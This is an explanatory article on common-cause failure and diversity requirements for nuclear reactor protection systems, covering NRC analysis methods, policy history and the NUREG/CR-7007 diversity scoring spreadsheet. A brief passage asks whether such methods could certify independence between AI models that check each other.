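# Diversity requirements in nuclear and avionics certification, and whether they could certify independence between AI models

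## What is a common-cause failure, and what is diversity meant to do about it?

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more systems from one shared cause. It matters most for equipment that engineers have deliberately duplicated, such as the computers that shut down a nuclear reactor or steer an airliner, because one cause can disable the original and every backup together. The standard defence is diversity, which means making the duplicates differ in technology, supplier, design team or the quantity they measure, so that a single cause is less likely to affect all of them. For example, some of a reactor's emergency cooling pumps may run on electricity and others on steam, and the pumps may come from different manufacturers (Wyman and Johnson, 1997, *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*).

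A channel is one of two or more systems that can each perform or check the same function. Nuclear engineers often use the word more narrowly. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a channel as the hardware and software from a sensor up to the device that counts the channels' votes. Redundancy means having more than one channel, whether or not the channels differ, so four copies of one computer are as redundant as four computers of different makes.

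Older documents and current avionics documents use "common-mode failure" or "common-mode error" for much the same thing. *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (Wood, Korsah and colleagues, 2015) notes that some standards reserve "common-mode" for the narrower case in which the systems also fail in the same way. NRC staff have replaced "common-mode failure" with "common cause failure" in the wording of their policy.

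### Four computers, one program

Suppose a reactor has four identical computers for tripping it, which means shutting it down quickly by inserting its control rods. Each computer has its own sensors and power supply, all four run the same program, and the reactor trips when any two of them call for it. Suppose also that a broken component leaves any given computer unable to act on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to trip. The automatic trip fails only if at least three of the four computers are out of action together. If the breakages are independent, that happens on about four demands in a billion.

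Breakages like these come from random faults, which the nuclear standards collected by Wood and colleagues attribute to physical or chemical effects that may occur at any time. Redundancy works well against random faults because wear seldom disables three machines in the same hour. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specification, design or coding, so every identical copy has it.

A fault in the program can defeat all four computers at once. For example, a programmer might mishandle a combination of pressure and temperature readings that occurs on one demand in 10,000. When it occurs, all four computers read nearly the same values, run the same code and fail to call for a trip. The reactor then loses its automatic shutdown on one demand in 10,000, which is as often as this fault would defeat a single computer and about 25,000 times as often as broken components defeat the vote. Adding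 more computers that run the same program would not help.

Something close to this happened at the Turkey Point plant in Florida, in a case that Wyman and Johnson recount. The plant's load sequencer, which connects emergency equipment to the diesel generators step by step, used several redundant programmable controllers. Engineers had added a self-test feature to confirm that the controllers worked. Each controller was supposed to abandon its self-test and resume normal operation if the plant needed its generators, but a bug in the feature's code prevented this. When the call for the generators came, all the controllers were in self-test, and none resumed normal operation. The failure did no harm because it happened during a testing operation.

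Hardware can have systematic faults too. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the breakers that should have cut power and tripped the reactor all had the same unlubricated mechanism, with a spring too weak to overcome the friction, and none of them would trip on low voltage. But Wyman and Johnson argue that shared causes usually make hardware units fail at different times, because the units differ slightly in manufacture, surroundings and use. The failures then look random, and the chance that all the redundant units fail at once stays small. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, and nearly identical inputs trigger them at nearly the same moment. In their view, good quality control can even make matters worse, because it makes the units more alike.

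A hardware or software fault does nothing until something triggers it. Wood and colleagues describe a failure as a latent (undetected) fault plus a trigger, such as an unusual plant transient, an operator's action or a particular history of input signals. A common-cause failure therefore needs the same or a related fault in several channels and a trigger that reaches them together, or too close together for repairs in between. Such a failure can stop equipment from working or make it act when it shouldn't, for instance by starting a safety system in a plant that is running normally.

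NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance the agency's staff use to review digital equipment for reactors, states that digital systems, apart from a few fairly simple designs, are so complex that nobody can fully test them or know all the ways they might fail. Wyman and Johnson reach the same conclusion from the number of input variations a complete test would have to cover. They say disciplined software engineering greatly reduces the number of bugs. This lowers the chance of a common-cause failure, but identical channels remain just as exposed to any bugs that survive.

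### Diversity and credit

A common-cause failure needs both a shared fault and a shared trigger, so diversity can target either. Programs written by separate teams in different languages may contain different faults. Channels that measure different quantities, such as neutron flux in the core and reactor pressure, may meet their triggers at different times even if each contains a serious bug. Preckshot sorts such differences into six types, including differences in the people who do the work and in the equipment they install.

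A diverse channel may also be used only to monitor another. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes Airbus flight controls in which one computer monitors a different computer, and the pair shuts itself down if the two disagree by more than a set margin. Other pairs, with a different mix of software, then take over. The monitor catches an error only if it does not make the same error at the same time.

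In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-mode failures. US reactor regulations now require designers to use techniques such as functional diversity "to the extent practical" to prevent the loss of protection. Credit is what a certifier allows in return for diversity. For example, many reactors have a separate system for when the main protection system fails to trip the plant. NRC reviewers may credit that system as a diverse way of tripping the reactor if the common-cause failure under review could not disable it too. The applicant has to document why the backup is "unlikely to be subject to the same" failure. The test does not include a numerical probability, and NRC staff hold that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are.

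Three families of rules award credit, each in its own currency:

- Nuclear regulators ask whether a shared fault could leave a reactor unprotected, and a suitable diverse system can close that finding.
- In avionics, certifiers assign each function or item a development assurance level, from A (the most rigorous) to E. They may accept a lower level in return for sufficiently independent channels, including dissimilar software, the industry's term for programs that developers produce separately to perform the same function.
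- Functional-safety standards cover protective equipment in general. The chief one is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and under it an engineer may assume a lower rate of common-cause failure when the channels differ.

### Development independence and failure independence

The word "independent" covers two properties in all three families, and much of the difficulty comes from sliding between them. Development independence is separation between the people, processes and materials that produced two channels. A certifier can look for it in contracts, staff lists, design records and parts lists. Failure independence is a statistical property of the finished channels. It holds when the probability that both fail equals the product of their separate failure probabilities:

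P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Bishop separates two assumptions behind writing several versions of one program. The first is that independent developments will produce different faults, and so make coincident failures less likely. The second, which he calls "much stronger", is that the versions will satisfy the product formula.

Suppose that each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, and that the pair fails only when both do. If the channels are independent, the pair will fail once in 1,000,000 demands. If they share every fault and meet the same triggers, the pair will fail once in 1,000 demands, and the second channel does not improve reliability. Most real pairs presumably lie somewhere between. Bishop's dependency factor D, the actual rate of coincident failure divided by the rate that independence predicts, measures where a pair lies.

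| Share of A's failures in which B fails too | Both channels fail | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 demand in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 demand in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 demand in 10,000 | 100 |
| All | 1 demand in 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the row for one failure in ten, the backup works in nine out of ten of the cases where the main channel fails. This makes the pair ten times as reliable as one channel, but the pair still fails a hundred times as often as the product formula predicts. An engineer who multiplied the two channels' failure probabilities would be right that the second channel helped, but would greatly overestimate how much.

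Carefully separating the teams does not by itself close this gap. Suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, because its physics is awkward or the specification covers it poorly. Two teams who have never met each write a program that handles every easy demand correctly and fails on a random tenth of the hard ones. Each program fails on one demand in 1,000. On a hard demand the chance that both fail is one in 100, so they fail together on one demand in 10,000, which gives a D of 100. The failures coincide this often because the same demands are hard for both teams. Bishop reports theoretical work that reaches this result in general form, and experiments with separately written programs have found coincident failures above the independent rate. D can also fall below 1 if the demands that are hard for one channel are easy for the other, which is the best reason for making the channels differ in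 kind as well as in authorship.

The records may also overstate how independently the systems were developed. Preckshot warns that different manufacturers do not guarantee different equipment, because many computer designs use the same chips and, in extreme cases, two suppliers buy the same circuit board from a third company, relabel it and sell it. The safety case would then list two suppliers for the same product. A shared specification is a more common link between systems, since two teams that faithfully follow the same mistaken requirement will both build the mistake.

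### Why the credit comes before the record

A certifier would like to know whether two channels fail independently. The direct way to find out is to count how often both fail, but this is impractical. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a pair fails together no more than once in a million demands would take about three million representative demands without a joint failure, and a protection system may go years without a single real demand. Simulated demands are easier to generate, but they support the claim only if they resemble what the plant will produce, including unusual combinations that nobody thought of.

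In *Risk implications of digital reactor protection system operating experience*, Bickel (2008) reviewed the first generation of digital reactor protection systems in the United States from 1984 to 2006, about 145 years of operation in total. He identified 141 events at seven plants, 26 of which involved some kind of common-cause mechanism, mostly among redundant sensors and channels. Those 26 events are good evidence that shared causes are a practical concern, though they were not 26 complete losses of reactor protection. Regulators did not have this record when they approved the systems, and they face the same difficulty with any new design, because its faults are specific to that design.

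Certifiers therefore give credit based on what they can inspect beforehand: who built each channel, from what, to which specification, and which measurements it relies on. They have to use this evidence, which is mostly about development, in place of evidence about failure. Even the nuclear industry has not settled how well this works. Wood and colleagues, writing for the US Department of Energy, identified the central question as "how much diversity is enough?" and found no comprehensive measure of diversity that could support wholly objective acceptance criteria.

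The same problem arises when one AI model reviews another's work. The second model is useful as a check only to the extent that it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Different developers or training data are differences in how the models were made, and it is an open question whether a certifier could use a checklist of such differences to predict, before deployment, how often the two models will be wrong together.

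## How does a nuclear regulator decide whether a digital protection system needs diversity?

In the NRC's standard method, an applicant assumes that identical computers have failed together during each accident the plant must survive, rather than estimating how often this would happen. The applicant then works out what happens next. If a different means still shuts the reactor down and cools it in time, the design has enough diversity. If not, the applicant must add a diverse system or justify leaving the gap.

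The approach dates from 1979, when NRC staff assessed a Westinghouse protection system called RESAR-414. They wanted to avoid analysing individual common-cause failures in detail, because there would have been too many. Analysts later adapted the method to designs from General Electric and Westinghouse, and Preckshot generalised it in his 1994 manual, NUREG/CR-6303. He wrote that analysts do not need to list every possible software error, since many different errors produce the same wrong output.

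### Assuming the failure

An analyst first divides the protection system into connected blocks. A block is the smallest part for which the analyst can credibly assume that an internal failure will not spread to other equipment. Typical blocks are a computer, a local network or a programmable controller. Software alone is never a block, because a defect in one small routine can corrupt other data and crash the whole computer.

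Deciding where one block ends and the next begins takes some judgement. Engineers know how to contain physical faults, using distance, electrical isolation and separate power supplies. Logical faults spread in less obvious ways, such as when one computer sends data that another cannot handle, or fails to send data that another is waiting for. Processors on circuit cards that plug into the same backplane (the shared connector inside a chassis) can nearly always interfere with each other, so they usually belong to one block. Preckshot also distrusts the claim that an operating system keeps two programs on one computer apart, since the separation is only as reliable as the operating system.

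The analyst then decides which blocks are identical and assumes that every copy of a block fails at once. In a plant with four divisions, meaning duplicate sets of protection equipment, the block fails in all four.

The analyst assumes that every output of the failed block takes the most harmful credible value. If software produces the outputs, they may have no relation to the inputs. In the manual's examples, the analysts also give no credit for features meant to catch failures. They assume that a watchdog timer, which should act when a computer stops responding, still receives its normal signal, and that self-diagnostic software finds only the malfunctions its designers anticipated. The fault therefore stays hidden until the accident exposes it. All the other blocks work correctly but respond to any false signals that reach them. The analyst repeats the exercise for each remaining set of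 identical blocks.

### Looking for something that still works

Defence in depth is the principle that several barriers should stand between a hazard and the public, all of which have to fail before anyone comes to harm. In a reactor's instruments and controls, Preckshot identifies four such layers, which he calls echelons of defence:

- The control system keeps the reactor within its normal operating range and deals with most disturbances.
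- The reactor trip system shuts the reactor down if the control system has not kept it in range.
- The engineered safety features actuation system starts emergency cooling and isolates the containment building.
- The monitoring and indicator system consists of the displays and manual controls that operators use. It is the slowest echelon but the most flexible, because operators can respond to events that nobody planned for.

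Normally the trip system acts when the control system has failed. Analysts may also assume that the trip system is not working and count on an ordinary control system to handle the accident, even though that system does not have to meet the standards for safety equipment.

All four echelons depend on sensors, so a fault in a shared sensor can impair more than one of them. If the control system and the trip system share a pressure sensor that reads too low, the control system may raise the pressure while the same false reading stops the trip system from acting. The analyst therefore has to check that the connections between echelons leave at least two of the four unimpaired.

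The accidents come from Chapter 15 of the plant's safety analysis report, which contains perhaps 20 or 30 events. For each event, the analyst fills in a chart with one column for each failed set of blocks. The upper half of the column lists the measurements lost to the failure. The lower half lists the protective actions the event requires and, beside each, a measurement that would still trigger it, or a zero if nothing would.

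One of Preckshot's charts covers a boiling water reactor in which all the valves on the main steam lines close by mistake. The steam has nowhere to go, so the pressure rises, which collapses steam bubbles in the core and increases its power. The reactor needs to trip. For every failure on the chart, something still trips it, such as the signal that the valves have closed, high neutron flux or high reactor pressure, even though some of the failures remove several measurements at once.

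The limits a plant must meet depend on the event. For upsets expected at least once in a plant's life, such as the loss of outside power, the radiation dose must stay below 10 per cent of the regulatory limit and the reactor's coolant system must stay intact. For accidents that are not expected but that the plant must survive, such as a large pipe break, the full dose limit applies, and the containment must hold as well. Analysts are very pessimistic about the computers, but they may make realistic assumptions about the plant's condition when the event begins, where the ordinary accident analysis would require conservative ones.

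Operators can serve as the diverse means too, provided the common-cause failure does not affect the displays they need. They must also have enough time and information to analyse the situation, act, and correct any mistakes they are reasonably likely to make.

Preckshot's sample summary for a pressurised water reactor lists at least one vulnerability for every group of events. He warns against reading much into this, because the samples come from unfinished analyses. Some of the apparent vulnerabilities came from inaccurate design information, and design changes dealt with others. The decision about whether to fix a weak point comes after the analysis has identified it.

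### Where probability comes back in

This method does not depend on measuring a very low rate of joint failure, which nobody can do before a system enters service. It also prevents an applicant from arguing that the software is so good that joint failure is not worth considering.

Probability enters the analysis only when the analyst decides which blocks are identical. In Preckshot's definition, two blocks are identical when the likelihood of a common-cause failure affecting both is not "acceptably low". The manual gives no numerical threshold. The analysis then assumes that identical blocks always fail together and that if one of two diverse blocks fails, the other keeps working. Under current NRC guidance, reviewers may likewise assume that diverse blocks function as designed.

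This scheme has no category for a partly dependent pair, such as a backup that fails in one of every ten cases where the main channel fails. The analyst has to treat that backup as either useless or perfect, so everything in the later analysis depends on whether the judgement about diversity was right.

The judgement in the manual's examples was fairly generous. The analysts assumed that two subsystems with different inputs and different logic had no common failure because their programs would differ in timing and logic, even though the same team might have written both. Preckshot notes elsewhere that two safety programs with no common fault of their own may still fail together through a shared operating system.

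### Six ways for channels to differ

To support the judgement, an analyst compares the blocks on Preckshot's six types of diversity, or attributes. Within each attribute, Preckshot lists specific ways of differing, or criteria, "in decreasing order of effect".

| Attribute | Criteria, most effective first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies; different approaches within one technology; different arrangement and connection of components | A non-digital trip circuit backs up a computer |
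| Equipment | Different manufacturers of fundamentally different designs; one manufacturer of fundamentally different designs; different manufacturers of the same design; different versions of the same design | Two computers from different makers use unrelated processor families |
| Functional | Different underlying mechanism; different purpose, control logic or means of actuation; different response time | One system inserts control rods and the other injects boron, which absorbs neutrons |
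| Human | Different company; different engineering managers in one company; different designers or programmers; different testers, installers or certifiers | Two companies each design one channel |
| Signal | Different quantities that sensors detect through different physical effects; different quantities that they detect through the same effect; the same quantity with a second set of similar sensors | One channel measures neutron flux and the other measures pressure |
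| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure; different timing or order of execution; different operating system; different programming language | Two programs decide when to trip the reactor by different calculations |

For equipment, Preckshot ranks fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers, consistent with his warning about relabelled circuit boards. He considers a different processor architecture especially powerful for computers, because it forces developers to use different compilers and other support programs too.

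Programming language comes last among the software criteria. He argues that modern languages have similar features and that the choice of language has little effect on a program's algorithms, timing or structure. He is cautious about software diversity in general, because separate programmers may make the same mistakes.

Human diversity is the hardest attribute to assess. Preckshot thinks management has the largest effect, because managers control resources and the culture in which engineers work. He also separates diversity from quality, since a company with little experience of reactor protection would be different from the main supplier but might make basic errors that an experienced company would avoid.

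Relay engineers once also counted it as diversity if one circuit tripped the reactor when it lost power and another needed power to trip it. Experience showed that this was less effective than they had supposed, even with relays. In a computer, a single instruction that reverses a signal would produce the same difference, so Preckshot gives it little weight.

The attributes overlap, as the processor example shows, and nobody adds them up. Preckshot offers rules of thumb instead. A non-digital subsystem easily counts as diverse from a digital one. Two digital subsystems count as diverse if they use different computers from different manufacturers and also have either some software diversity or some functional and signal diversity. If one developer builds both on similar equipment, they would probably need software diversity together with functional or signal diversity. The applicant has to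 document the argument in every case. The manual gives no measurements to support the rankings or the combinations, which rest on the judgement of experienced engineers, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about a borderline case.

Diversity also does not replace physical and electrical separation. Preckshot assumes that diverse equipment will fail together if its parts depend on each other, for instance through a shared power supply.

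### From a design criterion to a four-point policy

The legal requirement to use diversity "to the extent practical" comes from General Design Criterion 22, which the NRC's predecessor published in final form in 1971. The criterion does not define how much diversity is enough. The introduction to the criteria lists simultaneous, nonrandom failures of redundant protection equipment among the matters for which the agency had not yet worked out suitable requirements.

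The NRC later required diversity by rule for one scenario, the anticipated transient without scram, in which the control rods fail to go in during an expected upset such as a loss of feedwater. The 1984 rule requires pressurised water reactors to have equipment, diverse from the reactor trip system, that starts auxiliary feedwater and trips the turbine. Boiling water reactors need a diverse system for inserting the rods. Every plant therefore has some diversity without having to derive it from an analysis.

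Computers required something more general, because they were about to take over many protective functions at once. In July 1993 the Commission, the agency's governing body, approved a four-point position:

1. The applicant assesses the defence in depth and diversity of the proposed system and shows that it has dealt with vulnerabilities to common-cause failure.
2. The applicant analyses each assumed common-cause failure for every event in the accident analysis, using realistic assumptions, and demonstrates adequate diversity for each event.
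3. If a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the applicant provides a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one, and documents why that means is unlikely to suffer the same failure.
4. The main control room has displays and manual controls, independent of the computers and diverse from them, with which operators can start critical safety functions.

The Commission classed these failures as "beyond design basis", the term for accidents that are possible but that designers judged too unlikely to consider fully, so it allowed realistic assumptions in the analysis. If the analysis showed that a failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of protection. This could be equipment below safety grade, provided it was good enough for the job.

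### What the NRC now accepts instead of diversity

The industry wanted other ways to resolve a finding. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), its US trade association, drafted guidance, NEI 20-07, under which applicants could address software common-cause failures in their most important systems by analysing hazards and controlling them in the design, without necessarily installing a diverse backup. In 2022 NRC staff asked the Commission to allow risk-informed approaches, including the option of not providing diverse automatic actuation. The Commission agreed, with edits, in May 2023. The staff published draft guidance to carry out the new policy that October, and the only comments they recorded and answered came from NEI.

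The final guidance is Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19, the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). Under the revised policy, an applicant has to show that a common-cause failure "can be reasonably prevented or mitigated or is not risk significant". The NRC requires a diverse means only when the failure is risk significant and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate.

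The amount of analysis depends on what the system does. NRC (2020) proposed this graded approach in an earlier draft revision. A reactor trip system needs a detailed assessment. The chiller that cools the control room needs a less rigorous one, because operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down if necessary. Equipment of the lowest significance needs no detailed assessment, as long as it isn't connected to anything more important and a failure analysis shows that the plant could cope without it.

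For systems that need the detailed assessment, an applicant may be able to remove a common-cause failure from consideration, for example through diversity within the system. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function without the others, and the parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications modules whose failure could defeat that function. Reviewers also look for shared engineering and maintenance tools, which could introduce the same error into parts that otherwise have nothing in common.

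Testing is another way, but only very simple devices can meet the conditions. The tests have to cover every combination and sequence of inputs, every logic path and every change between operating modes. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million input combinations, which is manageable. But it has about a trillion ordered pairs of combinations, and testing these alone would take about 35 years at a thousand tests per second.

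Applicants can also propose other design measures if they identify the causes of failure each measure addresses and explain how they will demonstrate that it works. One example in the guidance is a watchdog timer that does not depend on the system's software and puts the equipment into a safe state. This partly departs from the 1994 manual, whose examples assumed that such timers would not help. Applicants can make a qualitative argument based on the design's features, development quality and operating experience only for less important systems.

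If the failure remains possible, the applicant can rely on an existing system, a new diverse system or the operators to limit its effects. Equipment that the plant installed for transients without scram can serve as the existing system, but only if it responds to the same events as the new computers. If the applicant relies on operators, it has to validate that they can perform the actions claimed in the safety case, and the manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the failure could affect. The applicant needs no further measures if analysis shows that the plant would stay within its limits anyway. The dose limits are essentially those of the 1994 manual.

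### The risk-informed route

The largest change is that an applicant can now use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core. In the simplest version, the analyst sets the probability of the common-cause failure to 1 and compares the result with a baseline in which it never happens:

increase in risk = core damage frequency if the failure is certain − core damage frequency if it never happens

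The failure is not risk significant if the increase is less than one in a million per year and the corresponding increase for a large early release of radioactivity is less than one in ten million per year. Standard design, verification and validation are then enough to address it, but the applicant must still show adequate safety margins and defence in depth.

Suppose that a plant needs its new digital system once every ten years, and that its other equipment and its operators fail to cope without it on one such occasion in 200,000. The increase is 0.1 × 1/200,000, or one in two million per year, which passes. If they instead fail on one occasion in 1,000, the increase is one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times over the limit. The calculation still assumes that the digital system fails, and estimates the consequences. Plants that already have good diverse backups pass more easily, so an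 applicant who avoids installing new diversity this way may be relying on old diversity.

The guidance also allows a conservative probability below 1 for the common-cause failure, which is a greater break with the original logic. With an assumed probability of one in 1,000, the second plant's increase would fall to one in ten million per year, well below the limit, without any change to the plant. That result would depend on a probability that the same NRC staff say traditional design analysis cannot predict. As safeguards, the applicant must give a technical basis showing that the plant keeps adequate defence in depth at that probability, and must assess how the assumption affects the uncertainty of the result.

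NRC staff warn that some of the models leave out details of digital hardware and software, or how systems depend on each other. If one computer controls several functions, its failure can do more damage than separate failures of those functions would in total, so a model that omits these dependencies would underestimate the increase in risk.

For risk-significant failures, the applicant has to justify its measures more thoroughly the larger the increase in risk. A quantitative method can score a design's diversity, but NRC staff say that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the only basis for a decision.

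### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has since proposed changes to its regulations, though they would not alter this process much. In December 2025 it proposed adopting the 2018 edition of the IEEE standard for reactor safety systems, in NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025). The 1991 edition, which the regulations currently use, has no clause on common-cause failure. The 2018 edition has one, but the NRC would make only its first sentence binding, which requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The agency would treat the rest as guidance, partly because the methods listed there do not include the flexibility that the Commission approved in 2023. Revision 9 would remain the guidance for reviewers. The proposal does not specify how much diversity would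 satisfy the requirement.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader package of rules, with 45 days for comment (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*). According to Power Magazine, the package combines 17 measures, on subjects from emergency planning to licence renewal, under a 2025 executive order that told the agency to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The NRC announced that the package would offer more risk-informed alternatives to traditional requirements, including for safety analyses. It would also add formal definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event". These could matter for digital systems, because the diversity assessment's use of realistic assumptions depends on common-cause failure being beyond the design basis. The published summaries do not mention any change to that classification.

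The technical guidance is also still developing. In March 2026 the NRC released two draft volumes titled *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

### Other regulators

International standards address the same concern but put more emphasis on how designers separate systems. IEC 62340, a nuclear standard on coping with common-cause failure, calls for independence between systems that perform diverse functions for the same safety goal, between a main system and a less important one that backs it up, and between redundant channels. A companion standard, IEC 60880, covers software for the most important safety functions and includes defences against common-cause failures that software might introduce.

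European and some non-European regulators maintain a common position on licensing safety-critical software, which treats software diversity as a licensing issue in its own right. British practice also limits the reliability an applicant may claim for a single computer-based system.

None of these documents gives a general threshold for sufficient diversity. The International Atomic Energy Agency's TECDOC-1848, a technical report on criteria for diverse actuation systems, found no agreement among countries on how much diversity is adequate.

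## How did the NRC try to measure how much diversity is enough?

The NRC published its own attempt at a threshold in 2010, in *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007). Wood, Belles and colleagues (2010), most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote it for applicants whose analysis had already found that a protection system needed more diversity. These applicants can adopt one of three standard combinations of differences or justify another. To help with the justification, the report provides a spreadsheet that scores a design. A design passes if it scores at least as high as the average of 15 earlier designs and expert recommendations. The score compares a design with what engineers have already chosen or recommended, so it does not estimate how often the channels would fail together.

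Applicants had struggled to combine the criteria in Preckshot's 1994 manual. According to Wood and colleagues, applicants usually concluded that human diversity left them with the least regulatory uncertainty, although Preckshot had found it the hardest attribute to assess.

### Seven attributes and 25 criteria

Wood and colleagues kept Preckshot's criteria but rearranged his six attributes into seven. The 1994 manual was written on the assumption that the next generation of safety systems would run on ordinary computers. By 2008 applicants were also proposing custom chips, field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular job) and magnetic logic. The new scheme therefore splits equipment diversity into two attributes, one for who made the equipment and one for how it processes logic. Software diversity becomes logic diversity, so that it also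 covers functions built into circuits. Human diversity becomes life-cycle diversity, because readers might have taken "human" to mean the plant's operators.

The scheme also separates intentional diversity, which the designers specify, from inherent diversity, which follows from another choice. For example, designers who back up a computer with analog circuits have intentionally chosen a different technology. They don't have to specify a different operating system, because analog circuits have none. Reviewers can therefore look for intentional differences in the specification and expect inherent ones from the technology, but they still have to confirm that nothing in the design has cancelled the inherent ones.

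### Three standard combinations

Wood and colleagues surveyed nine nuclear plants outside the United States, along with spacecraft, aircraft, chemical plants and railways, to find out which combinations engineers use in practice. They then defined three baseline strategies and grouped them by technology, because reviewers can easily see a difference in technology and it usually brings other differences with it.

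| Strategy | How the channels differ | Main example | Intentional criteria | Inherent criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fundamentally different technologies, such as analog and digital | Sizewell, United Kingdom | 7 | 11 |
| B | Different approaches within one technology, such as microprocessors and FPGAs | Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 9 | 8 |
| C | Different architectures within one approach, such as two unrelated microprocessors | Backup systems that use a different microprocessor from the main protection system | 12 | 2 |

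The last two columns count the criteria that each baseline includes. The more alike the technologies are, the more differences the designers have to specify themselves. Under strategy C, they must choose different algorithms, runtime environments (such as operating systems) and programming languages, which all differ automatically under strategy A. All three baselines also include the functional and signal diversity that nuclear plants traditionally use, and require a different company to design each channel.

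Sizewell has a primary protection system that runs on microprocessors and a secondary one that uses magnetic logic elements. Separate teams developed the two systems, which have separate sensors. The secondary system has a somewhat narrower role, mainly covering the events likely to happen most often.

The argument for strategy A is that microprocessors and analog modules work differently. A microprocessor converts its inputs into numbers and executes instructions one after another, while analog modules respond to their electrical inputs directly and in parallel. The two have few parts in common and respond differently to timing and to their surroundings. They also require different skills and tools, so Wood and colleagues expect their engineers to understand the specification differently and be less likely to misread it in the same way. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

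The baselines have variants (one for A, two for B and four for C) that relax a requirement if the applicant meets a condition. For example, both channels may come from one manufacturer if its quality programme meets NRC requirements, and they may share an operating system if that system is simple enough.

Wood and colleagues described a possible strategy D, for channels made from the same basic components, but did not develop a baseline for it. An applicant would have to use evidence other than diversity, such as operating experience or quality assurance, to show that the shared platform is not a credible source of common-cause failure. They did not rule out that an applicant could do this.

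### Turning a design into a score

The spreadsheet uses two sets of weights. The first set covers the criteria within each attribute and comes from Preckshot's ranking:

criterion weight = (number of criteria − rank + 1) / sum of the ranks

In an attribute with three criteria, the ranks add up to 6, so the weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, or 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. In an attribute with four criteria, they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Wood and colleagues defend the ranking by arguing that the NRC and the industry had used it for more than a decade without revising it. However, the ranking gives only an order. The even spacing between the weights is a further assumption, which makes the top criterion in an attribute worth three or four times as much as the lowest.

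The second set covers the attributes themselves and comes from the survey:

attribute weight = times the 15 designs used the attribute's criteria / (15 × the most criteria one design could use)

| Attribute | Uses counted | Most that one design could use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 15 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Signal | 39 | 3 | 0.867 |
| Logic | 44 | 4 | 0.733 |
| Life-cycle | 41 | 4 | 0.683 |
| Logic processing equipment | 29 | 3 | 0.644 |
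| Function | 27 | 3 | 0.600 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 15 | 4 | 0.250 |

To score a design, an analyst adds up the weights of the criteria it meets within each attribute, multiplies each sum by the attribute's weight, adds the results and multiplies the total by 100. The analyst then divides this score by 271, the average for the 15 designs. The design has enough diversity if the result is at least 1.

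### One example, line by line

The worked example is a pressurised water reactor with a microprocessor-based protection system. The owner has found through analysis that if a common-cause failure disabled the system's logic during a large pipe break, the plant might exceed its safety limits. The owner first scores the diversity within the existing system, then designs an analog backup with parts from another manufacturer and scores its diversity against the existing system.

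| Attribute | Existing system | Analog backup |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | (0.5 + 0.167) × 1.000 = 66.7 points |
| Equipment manufacturer | 0 | 0.4 × 0.250 = 10.0 points |
| Logic processing equipment | 0 | (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) × 0.644 = 45.1 points |
| Function | (0.5 + 0.333) × 0.600 = 50.0 points | (0.5 + 0.333 + 0.167) × 0.600 = 60.0 points |
| Life-cycle | 0 | (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) × 0.683 = 47.8 points |
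| Signal | (0.5 + 0.333) × 0.867 = 72.2 points | 0.5 × 0.867 = 43.4 points |
| Logic | 0.4 × 0.733 = 29.3 points | (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) × 0.733 = 73.3 points |
| Total | 152 | 346 |
| Total divided by 271 | 0.56 | 1.28 |

The existing system already has the traditional nuclear diversities. It can protect the plant through different physical mechanisms and different control logic, and it measures different quantities, some through different physical effects and some through the same one. It also receives credit in the spreadsheet for different algorithms, because different functions need different calculations. It scores zero on the other four attributes, and its total is well below the threshold.

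The backup loses some signal points because it relies on one further measurement, the water level in the pressuriser (the tank that controls the reactor's pressure). It gains more points than this elsewhere, mostly through inherent credit. The analyst ticks only five criteria for the backup: a different technology, three kinds of functional difference and a different measured quantity. The spreadsheet then fills in 12 more, which contribute 193 of the 346 points.

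Most of this inherent credit comes from ticking one box. If an analyst marks only "different technologies", the design scores 243 points under the spreadsheet's rules, or 90 per cent of the passing score. Also marking "different underlying mechanisms", such as control rods in one channel and boron in the other, raises the score to 273, which passes. The design gets no credit for signal diversity, so both channels could read the same sensors.

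Wood and colleagues tell users to guard against results like this by justifying every criterion, making sure that the credited differences address the common-cause failures the analysis found, and removing inherent credit that does not apply. For example, if one company makes both channels, the user has to cancel the credit for different manufacturers, which the spreadsheet awards automatically when the technologies differ. Strategy A treats different manufacturers and different design companies as choices that the designers must make deliberately, but the spreadsheet assumes both, and together they are worth 37 points.

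### What the weights rest on

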